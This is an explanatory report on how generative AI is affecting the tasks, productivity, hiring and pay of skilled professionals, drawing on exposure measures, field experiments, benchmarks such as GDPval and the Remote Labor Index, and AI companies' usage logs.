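# How Generative AI Is Changing Hiring, Tasks and Pay for Skilled Professionals: The Evidence So Far

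## What makes a professional's job exposed to AI?

Generative AI is software, mostly running on large language models, that produces text, code, images or analysis on request. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought it to the general public, and economists have since tried to measure its effect on the work, hiring and pay of knowledge workers. Knowledge workers, or professionals, are people such as programmers, lawyers, accountants and journalists, who mainly analyse, write, design, advise or make decisions for a living and have usually been through higher education. Economists don't yet know whether employers will end up wanting fewer of them or more.

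Economists treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, which are units of work such as drafting a contract clause. Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. Adoption is actual use by a worker or a firm. Lawyers at a firm that bans chatbots, for example, have high exposure but no adoption. People who use AI may hand it a task (automating use) or do the task with its help (complementary use, which some datasets call augmentation), and the same person can do both.

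### What the tools can do

Exposure depends on what the software can do, and that has changed a great deal. The chatbots of 2022 answered questions, drafted short texts and wrote snippets of code, which a person then copied into other programs. The most widely used exposure score, from 2023, assumed a model with a 2,000-word input limit and no access to recent facts, as Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) note in *Labor market impacts of AI*, a study from the AI company Anthropic.

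By late 2026 a growing share of the work goes through agents, programs that carry out a chain of steps (opening files, running code, sending messages) with little instruction. In its June report on the use of its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) described agents that can work for hours unattended. Documents and reports were the most common product of work conversations in its chat and Cowork apps, at 20%, ahead of explanations and email drafts. The report also shows that agents need much less steering. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article in those apps took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produced one in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had one human prompt.

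AI use is further along at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. But Anthropic builds these tools, so it is an extreme case and a poor guide to the typical office.

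### Tasks, output and jobs

A job's exposure to AI does not settle whether employment in it will rise or fall. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) supplied the framework that much of the research relies on, which describes three effects on the demand for labour. Automation takes some tasks away from people, which lowers demand (the displacement effect). It also makes production cheaper, so customers buy more and firms need more people for the work machines cannot do (the productivity effect). The economy also creates new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines, which always raises demand (the reinstatement effect). For example, an accounting firm might let software reconcile ledgers, win new clients because its fees have fallen, and assign staff to check the software's output. It could end up employing more accountants or fewer.

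How much extra work the lower price brings in depends on the price elasticity of demand: roughly, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. Take a research firm where 100 analysts write 1,000 reports a year, and let AI cut the labour needed per report by 20%. Assume that labour is the firm's only cost, that wages stay where they are, and that competition forces the price down by the same 20%. With an elasticity of ε, sales grow by a factor of 0.8^(−ε). Each report now needs only 0.8 times as much labour as before, so employment changes by a factor of

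0.8 × 0.8^(−ε) = 0.8^(1−ε).

The same technology can reduce or increase the number of analysts the firm employs, depending on how strongly customers respond to price. If the elasticity is 0.5, the firm sells about 1,118 reports and needs 89 analysts, a fall of about 11%. If it is 1, sales rise to 1,250 reports and all 100 analysts keep their jobs. If it is 1.5, the firm sells nearly 1,400 reports and employs 112 analysts, a rise of about 12%.

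The assumptions matter as much as the elasticity. If a firm keeps its old price, it sells no more reports than before and needs 20 fewer analysts, however elastic demand is. If labour makes up only half the cost of a report and the other costs stay the same, the price falls by just 10%, and demand needs an elasticity of about 2.1 to keep employment level. The example also leaves out new tasks, such as checking what the AI wrote, which would add back some of the labour saved.

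### How researchers score exposure

To take the framework to data, researchers need to know which tasks AI can reach. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, started from O\*NET, a US government database that lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations, and gave each task one of three ratings:

- E1 if a language model alone could cut the time the task takes by at least half at equal quality, meaning that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped.
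- E2 if the model alone could not do that, but additional software built on top of it could.
- E0 if neither could.

An occupation's score is then

β = E1 + 0.5·E2,

where E1 and E2 stand for the shares of its tasks with each rating. The half weight reflects the extra investment that building the software takes. Eloundou and colleagues also reported a lower bound, which counts E1 tasks alone, and an upper bound, which counts E2 tasks in full. The distance between the two is large. By the human ratings, the average occupation had 14% of its tasks exposed on the narrow count and 46% on the wide one, with β at 30%.

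People with experience of reviewing model output produced one set of ratings, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, produced another. The two sets agreed on β about two-thirds of the time. The human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, which the authors acknowledge may have skewed their judgement of unfamiliar jobs. The authors also call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary".

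Professionals rank near the top for exposure. Survey researchers, writers, translators and public relations specialists had a human-rated β above 80%, and GPT-4 rated mathematicians at 100%. Occupations that rely on programming and writing tended to be more exposed, while those that rely on science and critical thinking tended to be less exposed. O\*NET sorts occupations into five groups by the preparation they require. In the group requiring the least preparation, no one worked in an occupation with a β above 50%. In the fourth group, where a bachelor's degree is typical, 34.5% of workers did. The share dropped to about 26% in the top group, which includes lawyers and pharmacists.

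Usage-based measures start from what people actually ask AI to do, whereas scores like β come from judgements about what it could do. The Anthropic Economic Index matches anonymised conversations with Claude to the O\*NET tasks they most resemble and classes them as automating or complementary. Its weakness is that Claude's users are not representative of the workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations generate 32% of consumer Claude conversations but make up 3.4% of US employment. A high usage score may therefore mean that AI suits an occupation's tasks, or only that people in that occupation like Claude. When Yin and Ogut changed only the platform data behind the exposure score in an employment analysis, the estimated effect varied by a factor of 1.9. Reweighting the platform data to match the workforce shrank the estimates by 42% to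 93%.

Massenkoff and McCrory combined the two approaches in March 2026 in a measure they call "observed exposure". A task counts only if a language model could in theory speed it up and Claude's traffic includes enough work-related use for that task. Use that automates the task gets full weight, and use that complements the worker gets half. The occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. The table shows how to calculate both scores for a hypothetical financial analyst who spends a quarter of the week on each of four tasks.

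| Task | Rating | Value in β | Use seen in Claude's traffic | Value in observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting market commentary | E1 | 1 | Complementary | 0.5 |
| Extracting figures from company filings | E2 | 0.5 | Automating | 1 |
| Updating the firm's forecasting model | E2 | 0.5 | None | 0 |
| Meeting clients | E0 | 0 | None | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.50** | | **0.38** |

The gap is much wider in the real data. For computer and mathematical occupations, Massenkoff and McCrory put theoretical exposure at 94% and observed exposure at 33%. Among individual occupations, computer programmers had the highest observed exposure at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers were at 67%, and financial analysts also ranked high. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, had no observed exposure.

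Actual office use is probably higher than these figures, since they cover only one company's products. In a survey Anthropic ran in spring 2026, Claude users thought AI could do a larger share of their work than observed exposure implied, but a smaller share than the theoretical score implied. Regular Claude users are not a neutral sample, and they were reporting what AI could do rather than what they had it do.

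### Why a high score does not predict job loss

These rankings were not intended to predict which professions will disappear. Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure without distinguishing AI that helps workers from AI that displaces them, so a β of 80% is consistent with either outcome. The analysts at the research firm above, for example, were equally exposed whether the firm went on to cut staff or to hire.

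A capability score may also reveal little about adoption. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising prescription refills as fully exposed, yet Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen Claude do it. They suggest that legal constraints, the need for human checks and missing software keep some feasible tasks from showing up in usage. Cost can also be an obstacle. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States but are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. Language models are far cheaper to run than robots, so cost should be much less of a barrier to automating office work.

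The tasks that AI cannot do matter too. Massenkoff and McCrory cite work by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb on jobs whose output is worthless unless every step goes right. Employment in such jobs may not change until AI affects every task. An average score doesn't capture this, because an occupation where AI partly helps with every task can get the same β as one where it fully handles half the tasks and none of the rest.

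Past forecasts of this kind have a poor record. A well-known study classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, but most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth a decade later. Massenkoff and McCrory compared AI exposure with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034 and found no correlation with β alone. Observed exposure did slightly better, with projected growth 0.6 points lower for every 10 percentage points of exposure. Much of that link comes from who uses Claude, since it shrank by 45% when Yin and Ogut reweighted the measure to match the actual workforce. Agreement with a government forecast is also a weak test because the forecast may be wrong.

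### Comparing groups over time

Exposure scores let researchers sort workers into groups and compare how those groups fare. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US payroll records from the company ADP and ranks occupations by β. The table illustrates the method with the paper's figures for employment of workers aged 22 to 25, with November 2022 set to 100.

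| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths of occupations | 100 | 89 | −11 |
| Three least exposed fifths | 100 | 110 | +10 |

Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell 11 points, from 100 to 89 (top row). It rose 10 points in other occupations, and the method assumes that exposed occupations would have shared in that rise, reaching 110. The difference between the two changes is −11 − 10 = −21 points. Since 89 is 19% below 110, the paper reports a 19% shortfall, which it presents as a description, not an estimate of what AI caused.

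Attributing the shortfall to AI assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. A pre-trend, meaning a difference in the groups' paths that was already present before the event under study, is evidence against that assumption. If exposed occupations had been losing three points a year relative to the others since well before ChatGPT, the same drift over the three and a half years in the table would account for roughly half of the 21 points. The table can't show a pre-trend because both rows are set to 100 at the start, so careful studies also plot the years before the event. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did so and found some earlier divergence, particularly around the pandemic.

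Even if exposed occupations and the rest had followed perfectly parallel paths before 2022, there could still be a confounder, another cause that affects the same workers at about the same time and can be mistaken for the effect of AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. According to an analysis from the think tank Brookings, exposed occupations may also differ from the rest in their suitability for remote work, exposure to tariffs and reliance on immigrant labour. Researchers can control only for differences that somebody has thought of and measured.

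Exposure scores can be unreliable because they depend on which AI model assigns them. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three leading AI models apply the standard rubric to identical tasks, and the average scores differed by a factor of 3.6. They then ran a difference-in-differences analysis on each set of scores. Depending on the model used, the county-level result ranged from a significant negative effect to an insignificant positive one.

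AI may also affect the comparison group. If graduates who cannot find programming work because of AI take jobs in less exposed occupations, employment there rises, and the gap between the groups overstates the number of jobs lost. If AI instead reduced hiring equally in both groups, the comparison would show no effect.

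## How much more do professionals produce with AI?

Experiments avoid many of the problems of comparing occupations, because the researchers decide who gets the AI. If they assign it at random, interest rates and remote work affect both groups alike, and any difference in output beyond chance comes from the AI. In most experiments people with AI finish sooner, often by 15% to 40%, and graders usually rate their work at least as highly. The gain for a whole job is much smaller. Most of the experiments cover only a few hours of work, with models that are now several generations old.

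### The early experiments

Noy and Zhang (2023) ran one of the first experiments, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They paid 453 marketers, grant writers, data analysts, managers and other graduates to do two writing tasks typical of their own occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Each task was meant to take 20 to 30 minutes. Everyone did the first without AI, and before the second a randomly chosen half got access to ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group took 40% less time than the others, and experienced people from the same occupations, who graded the work blind, rated its quality 18% higher. People who had done badly on the first task gained most. Many participants handed in ChatGPT's text with little or no editing, which they could do because the tasks required no knowledge of a particular client or company.

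*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) studied 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some with GPT-4 and some without. One assignment was 18 small tasks involved in inventing and launching a new shoe. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% higher.

The researchers designed another assignment to lead the model to a wrong answer. The consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, and the figures were misleading to anyone who didn't read the notes closely. About 84% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. Graders still preferred the AI users' written recommendations, even when the answer was wrong. The "jagged frontier" in the paper's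 title refers to the way AI can do one task well and another badly when both look equally hard to a person.

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the best-known early study from a real workplace, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed about 5,000 customer support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. They compared agents who already had the assistant with those still waiting for it, but access was not randomised. The assistant suggested replies that agents could use or ignore during live chats. Agents with access resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced resolved about 30% more. The most experienced became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. New agents with the assistant performed as well after two months as agents without it did after six.

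### Programming and legal work

Programmers have taken part in more of these experiments than most other professionals, and the results vary widely. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. Ninety-five programmers were asked to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, and those with Copilot took 56% less time. Writing a small program from scratch suits such a tool very well, because there is no existing code to understand and nobody has to maintain the result.

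Trials in companies found a smaller gain. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) combined three experiments covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large manufacturer. Each company gave Copilot to a random selection of its developers first. Those who used it completed 26% more pull requests (batches of changes submitted for inclusion in the shared code), though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers used Copilot more and gained more from it.

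A later experiment found that AI instead slowed experienced developers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, of 16 developers working on large open-source projects they had known for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks from these projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

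The developers had knowledge of their code that the models lacked, and they held it to high standards. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, so they spent a lot of time reading code they then rejected. The sample was small, the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower, and the tools date from the first half of 2025. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times may matter for longer than the slowdown, because it casts doubt on surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

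Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, working on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that with AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new recruits 4% less. Both results are consistent with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they did not want to do by hand. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

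All this probably makes the measured speed-up too low, since the missing people and tasks are the ones AI was expected to help most. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't tell from its experiment how much more. Self-reported gains are far larger. In a survey by METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work as of March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group analysed, and METR suspects this is because they had in mind the earlier gap between perceived and measured effects.

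A randomised study in law also found productivity gains, though its participants were students. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) gave 127 advanced law students six assignments, including drafting a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint. The students worked without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview model or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up sources before it answers. Where the gains in productivity, measured as quality per minute, were statistically significant, they ranged from 34% to 140% with o1-preview and from 38% to 115% with Vincent AI. But o1-preview also led to more invented facts and citations, while students using Vincent AI made about as many of these errors as those without AI. The productivity measure does not reflect the harm a single invented case can do in a law firm, which can outweigh the time saved on the whole document.

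### Who gains most

Novices gained most in the writing experiment, the support centre and the company trials of Copilot. Similarly, consultants who had scored below average without AI improved by 43% on the shoe assignment, and the rest by 17%. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond suggest that the support assistant passed on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down. It had learned from past chats which replies worked, and suggested them to less experienced agents, who didn't yet know them as the best agents did. These results don't show whether AI makes beginners more attractive to hire or easier to do without.

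AI can instead help stronger performers more than weaker ones when the work depends on knowing what to ask for or recognising a bad answer. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) found that giving small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser had no average effect on business performance. The owners had to choose which advice to follow. Those whose businesses had been doing well did better with the adviser, and those who had been struggling did worse.

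Agents may also help experienced workers more, because the person still has to plan the work and review the result. *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* (Sarkar, 2025) found that among users of the code editor Cursor, more experienced developers accepted agents' work more often, perhaps because they gave clearer instructions. However, developers who accept more code do not necessarily produce more, and these developers were not in a randomised trial.

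METR's first trial showed that experience does not guarantee a gain. An expert whose own first attempt is usually right has little to gain from a tool that is often wrong, and has to spend time checking it. As the tools improve, experts should spend less time checking and may gain a great deal, especially if they can judge at a glance a result that would take a beginner an hour to verify. The early finding that AI narrows the gap between strong and weak performers therefore applies to chatbots and short, well-defined tasks, and may not hold for agents.

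### AI working alone

In all these experiments, a person remained in charge of the work. Researchers can also give AI the whole assignment and compare its work with a professional's.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of this kind. The test covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy, including lawyers, accountants and software developers. People with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task includes a request, often some reference files, and a finished product such as a legal brief, spreadsheet or slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the model's product with the human one without being told which was which. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

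The best model in the original test, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. In April 2026 OpenAI reported 84.9% for its GPT-5.5 model and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. This is rapid progress, but the scores are less exact than they look, since two human experts agreed on the better product only 71% of the time. Some graders could probably tell which work came from a model, because xAI's Grok model occasionally named itself. The Decoder, a news site, has suggested that graders may favor neat layout even when the content is no better, since models did better on slides and spreadsheets than on plain text.

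*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead tests AI on 240 complete freelance projects, mostly collected from professionals on the freelance platform Upwork. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the product the freelancer delivered. The projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements, 3D models, audio editing and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version and whether it is at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

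When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, the highest score in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the rise comes from a larger budget and a second agent that criticised Fable 5's drafts. The original agents could spend at most $30 per project, while Fable 5 could spend $150. The typical project had cost only $200 to commission from a person. Anthropic has since released newer models, so 15.8% probably understates what the best systems can do now.

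| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Tasks from 44 occupations | Freelance projects in 23 categories |
| Typical products | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch, 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | 84.9% | 6.25% |

GPT-5.5 thus matches or beats professionals on most GDPval tasks but fails nearly all Remote Labor Index projects. The kind of work matters more to this gap than project length, since the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer. Many of its projects require the agent to operate design software and judge how something looks, sounds or moves, which current models do poorly. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* found that 46% of failed projects were of poor quality and 36% were incomplete,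 with some projects falling into more than one category. GDPval is the better guide to what AI can produce in law or financial analysis, while the Remote Labor Index is the better guide for animation or architecture.

Both tests leave out much of what professionals do. GDPval supplies all the necessary context and excludes tasks that rely heavily on tacit knowledge or on talking to other people. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require dealing with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores on either would not mean that AI could automate a profession from end to end, because the tasks are too self-contained. For instance, a lawyer may need a week of phone calls to find out what the client wants, but a GDPval task would include that information from the start.

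Newer GDPval results are harder to interpret. In July 2026 OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) replaced wins and ties against professionals with results from GDPval-AA, a version of the test run by the company Artificial Analysis. A panel of judges compares models with one another, and the results are converted into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. In late November Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1,866, on a scale that fixes another AI model at 1,600. These ratings rank the models but don't show how they compare with a professional such as an accountant. AI judges can also be too generous. When the Center for AI Safety tested an AI judge on the Remote Labor Index, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human evaluators did, although it ranked the models in roughly the right order.

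AI seems to be improving steadily across ordinary text tasks. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, gathered more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers on over 6,000 tasks. They found that AI improved gradually across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of it suddenly mastering one narrow group while the rest stood still.

### Why a faster task is not an equally faster job

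Suppose an analyst spends a quarter of a 40-hour week drafting, and AI cuts drafting time by 40%, as it did for Noy and Zhang's participants. Drafting then takes six hours instead of ten, and the whole week's work takes 36 hours instead of 40. The saving is 10% of the week. If the analyst spends the four spare hours on the same mix of work, output rises by about 11%. In general, if AI saves a fraction *r* of the time on tasks that fill a share *s* of the week, output is multiplied by

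1 / (1 − *s* × *r*).

In this example, output rises by 11%, since 1 / (1 − 0.25 × 0.4) = 1.11. Even if AI did all the drafting instantly, output would rise by only a third, because the other 30 hours of work would remain. The 20% cut in labour assumed earlier for the research firm would require AI to save 40% of the time spent on half of its analysts' work.

Checking reduces the gain further. Suppose a professional spends an hour checking the AI's version of a seven-hour GDPval task, always notices a failure, and then redoes the task from scratch. With a success rate of 47.6%, the expected time is 1 + 0.524 × 7 = 4.7 hours, a third less than without AI. With a success rate of 84.9%, it is about 2.1 hours, or 71% less. On the Remote Labor Index, the median project takes a freelancer 11.5 hours and Fable 5 succeeds 15.8% of the time, so an hour of checking leaves a saving of only 7%. If checking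 takes two hours, the freelancer would be quicker without AI.

Some work is inherently slow to check. One project in the Remote Labor Index required realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude, misshapen model. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have accepted the work. Measures of time saved don't include the harm to a client who discovers the problem a month later.

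A firm's slowest step also limits its output. If the one editor who must approve every report is already fully occupied, faster analysts only lengthen the queue. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, an experiment with about 7,000 workers at large firms, half of whom received an AI tool built into their email, documents and meetings. Regular users spent about three and a half fewer hours a week on email, but their time in meetings did not change significantly. Workers can speed up their own email, but they need everyone's agreement to shorten a meeting. In Danish surveys, users estimated that AI saved them only about 3% of their working hours overall.

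Most experiments measure output that is easy to count, but more output does not always mean more value. A developer can submit more pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Some participants in METR's second trial said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they could use AI. They also chose different tasks when they had an agent. If a developer uses AI to build a chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand, AI has cut the time for that task by 90%. But if nobody would have spent ten hours on the chart, the firm has saved no time and has spent an extra hour to get it.

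## Which tasks go to AI, and what new work appears?

An accountant or a programmer can keep the same job title for years while the work changes. AI companies' usage logs show which tasks people bring to AI and how much of each task they hand over. Experiments, surveys and job advertisements give some idea of what people do instead. So far, people have handed over a good deal of drafting, coding and looking things up, and heavy users spend more of their day instructing AI and checking its output.

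### What people bring to AI

Writing is the main use of chatbots at work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) found that writing made up about 40% of work messages from individual accounts. About two-thirds of all writing requests, at work or elsewhere, asked the chatbot to edit, criticise or translate text the user supplied. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, 56% of work messages asked ChatGPT to do a task rather than give information or advice. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT this way at work as outside it.

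Claude's users do more programming, but their use is becoming more varied. Anthropic (2026) reported that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of conversations in its chat app in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier.

People do not always use AI for the core of their job. OpenAI found that at companies that use ChatGPT, almost half the messages from software and data staff concern coding, but only a tenth of those from finance staff involve analysis or calculation.

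Agents do a different mix of work from chatbots. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* shows that writing is still the most common use of ChatGPT among business customers, while nearly 75% of messages to agents are about coding or operating computer systems or other agents. Even in design departments, almost 60% of messages to agents involve coding. Between February and June 2026, the number of legal staff using OpenAI's agent Codex each week grew 108-fold, compared with fivefold for engineers, though legal staff must have started from a very low base.

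The tasks are also getting longer. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that about a quarter of individual Codex users had delegated at least one task that an AI model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. The Next Web points out that the figures all come from OpenAI, which profits from Codex.

### Automating and complementary use

The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations into five patterns, two of which it counts as automating and three as complementary. The examples below show a financial analyst using Claude.

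| Pattern | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automating | "Translate this report into German" |
| Feedback loop | Automating | Claude writes a formula, and the analyst pastes back error messages until it works |
| Task iteration | Complementary | The analyst and Claude revise a market commentary together |
| Validation | Complementary | The analyst asks Claude to check a finished valuation |
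| Learning | Complementary | The analyst asks how a new accounting rule works |

The distinction matters for employment because Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that young people's jobs declined mainly in occupations where AI use was automating.

In Claude's chat app, the complementary share fell and then partly recovered. It was 57% in the first edition of the Index, in early 2025, and 47% that August, when automating use briefly overtook it. PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives 52% for November 2025 and 53% for February 2026. Judging by these figures alone, people seem only slightly more willing to hand over whole tasks than at the start of 2025.

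But much of the work most suited to automation has moved out of the chat app. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% in the app and rose by 14% in the API, the interface through which other software (including Claude Code) calls the model. Anthropic found that API use was far more likely to be directive than app use. Automated sales outreach and automated trading each at least doubled their share of API traffic in three months. The share of API traffic classified as automation nevertheless fell sharply, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small calls, and each call is classified separately.

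Claude decides more for itself in some products than in others, even when people ask for the same thing, and this is a better sign of the change. In its June report, Anthropic rated this autonomy from 1 to 5 and found it 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the chat and Cowork apps. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same kind of task, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs. A gap remained when the products ran the same model. The product therefore affects how much people delegate, and more people are using agents.

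By June 2026, agents produced 64% of the tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI's business customers generated across Codex and ChatGPT. This figure overstates agents' share of tasks, since an agent may produce thousands of tokens to write a one-page answer. The share of professional AI use that automates tasks has probably risen since 2025, but no published data series measures it across products.

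People who had used Claude for at least six months were more likely than newer users to work through a task with it rather than give it a single instruction. Their conversations were also about four percentage points more likely to succeed, after adjusting for the task, model and country, though Claude itself judged the success. Conversations about the work of better-paid occupations involved about one and a half times as many rounds of back-and-forth as those about the work of the worst-paid third, which suggests that people still stay involved in difficult work.

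### What the logs miss

Each log covers only one company's products. An analyst who plans a report in ChatGPT, gets the data with Claude and edits the text in Microsoft Word appears in the logs as two unrelated users, neither of whom seems to have written a report. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out business accounts and Codex, and OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably underrepresents business and technical use.

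The logs also don't record what people do after the conversation ends. If someone asks for a contract summary in one message, the Index counts the conversation as automation, even if they then do much of the work themselves by spending an hour comparing the summary with the contract. It also counts the conversation as automation if they never open the summary.

The AI may also do work that is not part of the user's job. Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft studied 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot and recorded the user's goal separately from the AI's activity. The two did not overlap at all in 40% of conversations. For example, a user who asks how to print a document is trying to operate office equipment, while the AI is providing training. Counting that conversation as automated training would be a mistake if nobody would otherwise have hired a trainer.

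### Where the time goes

Researchers need to observe the rest of people's work to see what they do with the time AI saves them. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues did this for thousands of office workers in a trial of Microsoft's AI tool. Regular users saved time on email and finished documents somewhat faster, but the researchers detected no change in the number or mix of tasks people did. Workers got the tool individually, and their teams, deadlines and responsibilities stayed the same.

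Open-source programmers, who have more freedom to choose their work, did change what they worked on. GitHub gave Copilot free to the maintainers of its most popular projects. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann et al., 2024) compares maintainers just above the cut-off with those just below it, who should otherwise have been similar. With Copilot, coding took up about 12% more of their activity and project management about 25% less, partly because they worked more on their own and needed less help from others.

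Agents may have the opposite effect. In that study, Copilot suggested code while a person typed, which made coding more attractive. An agent writes the code itself, so the person has to decide what it should build and whether the result is good. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the median Anthropic employee now spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Some of the increase comes from the company's rapid growth and its hiring of non-technical staff, but meeting time also rose by 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone.

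AI also leads people to do work they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. They mentioned dashboards, documentation, extra tests and experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand. The figure is self-reported by enthusiastic users, but it helps to explain how output can rise a lot while working hours hardly change.

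### New work or added burden?

AI creates three kinds of task for its users: checking its output, connecting it to a firm's data and procedures, and supervising agents while they run. At Anthropic, this "meta-work" grew from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude. Examples in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) include writing specifications for groups of agents, giving agents performance reviews, and building an agent to sort through other agents' requests for attention.

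People cannot check everything their AI agents produce. Hochstein cites the company's estimates of how many hours an employee would need to read a week's output from their agents: 12 in marketing, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Engineers can run automated tests instead of reading every line, but lawyers have no equivalent test for a contract. The agents also spend 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person.

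In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, these tasks count as new work only if they raise the demand for labour. If an analyst used to spend ten hours extracting figures and now spends three hours checking an agent's figures, the checking is new, but the firm needs seven fewer hours of labour for the same report. The checking is better understood as a cost of automation, and would disappear if the agent stopped making mistakes. By contrast, an analyst who builds a tool that lets clients test their own forecasts has created something the firm can sell.

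Much of the new work so far looks like the first kind. More than half the Anthropic engineers surveyed said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work. Some spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to fix its code or understand code they had not written. This extra work can also fall on people who gain nothing from the AI. For example, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) records detecting chatbot-written homework as a new task for teachers in Denmark.

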